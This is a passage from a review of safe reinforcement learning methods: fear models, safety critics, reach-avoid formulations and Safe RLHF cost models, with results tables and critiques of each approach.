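On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The results in three Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the fear model increased reward and reduced deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road, the ordinary DQN earned nothing in the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but not the survival rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have accepted more deaths in exchange for points.

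They also tried the simpler remedy of training an ordinary DQN more often on the catastrophes, but it did no better than before. This is some evidence that a single-value learner needs more than extra examples of harm, though the simpler agent also lacked the warning zone that the fear model learned. An agent balancing a pole on a cart could not recover when the zone began only five steps before the pole fell, so the team extended it to 20 steps.

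Although the fear model F is separate, Q still combines reward and danger into one number. F predicts whether a catastrophe is near, not a discounted sum of future punishments. A theorem in the paper shows that if the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger zones, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With the λ of 40 that the team used on the hill, the same ε would allow a loss of 0.4, so the theorem offers little reassurance there.

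### Fear of a death the agent has never experienced

The fear model must be trained on some deaths before it can predict others. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach fear in advance. Their simulated agent had to find a goal along a pavement, and walking into the road ended the episode without any punishment. Before training the agent, they gave a memory network 38 short sequences of someone approaching the road and 38 of harmless movement. During training, the agent received a negative reward when its last few views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

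The table shows the results over five runs. An episode lasted at most 150 steps.

| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear based on single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold | 108 | 0.001 |

At best, fear made episodes about 18% longer, which shows some avoidance, but almost no agent found the goal. By comparison, an earlier method that started from a known optimal policy earned 0.77.

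The single-image agent failed because it received a small negative reward at every step and could do best by walking into the road to end the episode. Adding fear to the reward makes this possible, because dying stops the fear penalty. If the agent instead used a separate measure of danger to rule actions out, it would have no such penalty to avoid by dying.

### Critics that veto actions

A limit on accumulated cost can allow one very dangerous action if the rest are safe. Rong and colleagues contrast such soft constraints with hard ones, which check each action before the agent takes it. One way to check an action is with a safety critic, a network that predicts the chance of a future failure. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains one in much the same way as Q-learning. The target for an action is 1 if it leads straight to failure, and otherwise:

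target for risk(s, a) = γ risk(s′, a′)

A safety critic is a punishment value in which every failure counts as 1 and ends the episode. The agent can use it to rule out any action whose predicted risk is above, say, 1%, however large the reward. A split-value learner instead weighs punishment against reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh the punishment.

In the earlier example of the icy ledge, where a min backup offered no protection, a safety critic with a 1% limit would block the crossing once the critic had learned the risk. But the robot falls only once in 20 crossings on average, so it might cross many times before the critic's estimate became accurate.

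*Learning to be Safe* acknowledges the problem and trains the critic on unsafe actions before the real task begins. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) instead trains the critic to overestimate the chance of failure, so that it tends to err towards caution. An agent with such a critic may never find a good route that looks dangerous, as happened to the fearful agent in the T-maze. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) points out that critics are imperfect learned models too. Its method searches for cases where the agent behaves unsafely, then corrects the agent and its critic together.

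After a veto, the agent needs another action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes choosing one at random from those verified as safe or handing over to a backup controller. The safety guarantee depends on a reliable way to verify actions, which a learned critic alone can't provide. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) makes the smallest change to the proposed action that leads its critic to predict that the system will stay safe for a set number of steps.

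In Hu and colleagues' method, an expert, either a person or another program, takes over from the driving agent when predicted fear exceeds a threshold. The agent lowers the threshold in unfamiliar surroundings, so the expert takes over sooner, and it later learns from what the expert did. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving and in tests with a real mobile robot. The method requires an expert that can take over in time.

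*SCPO* (2023) multiplies each reward by its critic's estimate of the probability of staying safe, rather than using the critic to veto actions. A reward of 10 with a 20% chance of safety then counts as 2. This works only if rewards are positive. With a 20% chance of safety, a reward of −1 becomes −0.2, which makes the risky step more attractive than a safe one with the same reward.

### Reaching a goal and staying safe

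All these methods add up feedback over time or estimate a probability. A third approach records only the best and worst moments. Suppose r is positive only when the robot is inside its target area, and q is positive only when it is clear of every hazard. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, score a whole route by the smaller of two numbers:

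score = min(highest r, lowest q)

The score is positive only if the robot reaches the target at some point and never touches a hazard, either before or after reaching it. Suppose one route goes deep into the target (r = 5) but touches a hazard (q = −1), while another just enters the target (r = 1) and stays well clear of hazards (q = 2). The second route scores higher, with 1 against −1. Adding r and q would instead favour the first route, by 4 to 3.

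The best reach value and the best avoid value might depend on different routes, so an agent can't just learn both and take the smaller. That would repeat the robot's earlier mistake of counting the reward behind one door and the safety of another. Sharpless and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the two values in order. It first learns the avoid value of each state, which is the lowest q it will encounter from there on if it acts as safely as possible. It then treats the reward in each state as the smaller of r and that avoid value, so a target from which a crash is inevitable counts as a failure. In one of their tasks, a simulated F-16 has to enter a region of airspace without crashing afterwards.

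Unlike MaxPain's min, which assumes the most harmful actions, the min in this method takes the worst moment on the safest route available.

Sharpless and colleagues compared their algorithm with ten others, including several Lagrangian ones, on simulated robots, vehicles and the F-16. Across 1,000 test runs per task, it had the highest or second-highest success rate on every task. Most of the other algorithms often achieved one of the two objectives but seldom both. The test suited the new algorithm because it counted exactly the outcomes the algorithm was built to optimise, whereas the Lagrangian agents learned discounted sums.

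The mathematics assumes that the outcomes of actions are not random. When the researchers added random disturbances to a simulated running robot, their algorithm still outperformed the others at reaching a target safely under low and moderate disturbances. At the highest level, all the algorithms did equally badly. Their algorithm also lost its advantage unless the avoid value was trained on states that the main agent was visiting. Otherwise, training could improve danger avoidance in states the agent had no reason to visit. Wang and Uchibe's coupled policies in klDMP address a similar mismatch.

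Two values aren't always necessary for such goals. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) proves that the probability of reaching a target before a hazard equals the value of an ordinary additive reward. For example, an agent could receive 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, with the episode ending if it touches a hazard. Without discounting, its expected return is the probability of success. But a robot that falls down the stairs gets the same 0 as one that arrives too late, so this single value is useful only if the designer considers both failures equally bad.

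### Helpful and harmless language models

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off between helping users and avoiding harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the helpfulness judgements are used to train a reward model and the harmlessness judgements to train a cost model. The language model is then trained to maximise reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit and not straying too far from its original behaviour.

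*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) later compared Safe RLHF with reward-only training and with the paper's own method, PbCRL, which also learns a separate cost. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Training | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% |
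| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% |

The separate cost model seems to have improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the reward-only model had no measure of harm, so the comparison shows the value of measuring harm, not of keeping that measure separate. A fairer control would train one model on a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harm scores. The reward-only model also became less harmful during training, because helpful responses in these data tended to be harmless. Reward and safety usually conflict more for a robot that is rewarded for speed.

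*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for learning its cost model from pairwise comparisons, because the model has to give one response a higher cost even when both are harmless. In two examples, that model classified safe responses as unsafe. The paper proposes a cost model that scores each response by its meaning instead of learning from pairs. The method still measures harm separately, but it uses a fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier.

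A limit on average cost is also a weak safeguard for a chatbot. Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so if 99 harmless responses cost −3 each and one very harmful response costs 200, the average is −0.97, which meets a limit of 0. The harmless responses offset the harmful one, much as rewards cancel a punishment in a single-value learner. Two successors to Safe RLHF try to prevent this kind of failure. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model meets its limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

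These systems usually treat a complete response as a single action and give it one score for help and one for harm. They keep the two signals separate, but they do little to test whether an agent should learn separate predictions of distant reward and distant punishment.

### Preventing failures and learning from them

Methods that prevent failures and methods that learn from them have overlapping mechanisms, so Wang and Uchibe's distinction between the two is less sharp than it sounds.

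| Method | Stored measure of harm | Effect on the choice of action | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPain | Punishment if the worst actions follow | Counts against reward at a set weight | Mixing weight |
| Lagrangian method | Expected cost of the agent's own policy | Counts against reward at a learned price | Limit on average cost |
| Safety critic | Chance of failure | Rules actions out | Highest acceptable risk |
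| Intrinsic fear | Chance of a catastrophe soon | Lowers a single learned value | Size and reach of the fear |

A designer using a constrained method can set a limit on harm and check whether the agent exceeds it. MaxPain and its successors have no such limit. Their mixing weight doesn't correspond to any particular number of collisions, and nothing in their design guarantees that collisions will stay below a chosen number.

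In practice, though, constrained agents also learn from failures. A Lagrangian agent exceeds its cost limit before its multiplier rises enough to prevent it, and most safety critics need examples of harm. MaxPain might even be safer at the start of training, because one collision is enough for its min backup to begin passing predicted punishment back to earlier states, whereas a multiplier that starts at 0 gives cost no weight.

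No study found so far directly compares a MaxPain-style learner with a constrained learner. The two designs could also be combined by using a multiplier to set MaxPain's mixing weight. An experiment could train four agents in the same mazes, one for each combination of punishment value (expected or worst-case) and weight (fixed or set by a multiplier that is learned to keep cost under a limit). Counting collisions and successful trips from the first episode would show whether the worst-case predictions, the cost limit or both made learning safer.
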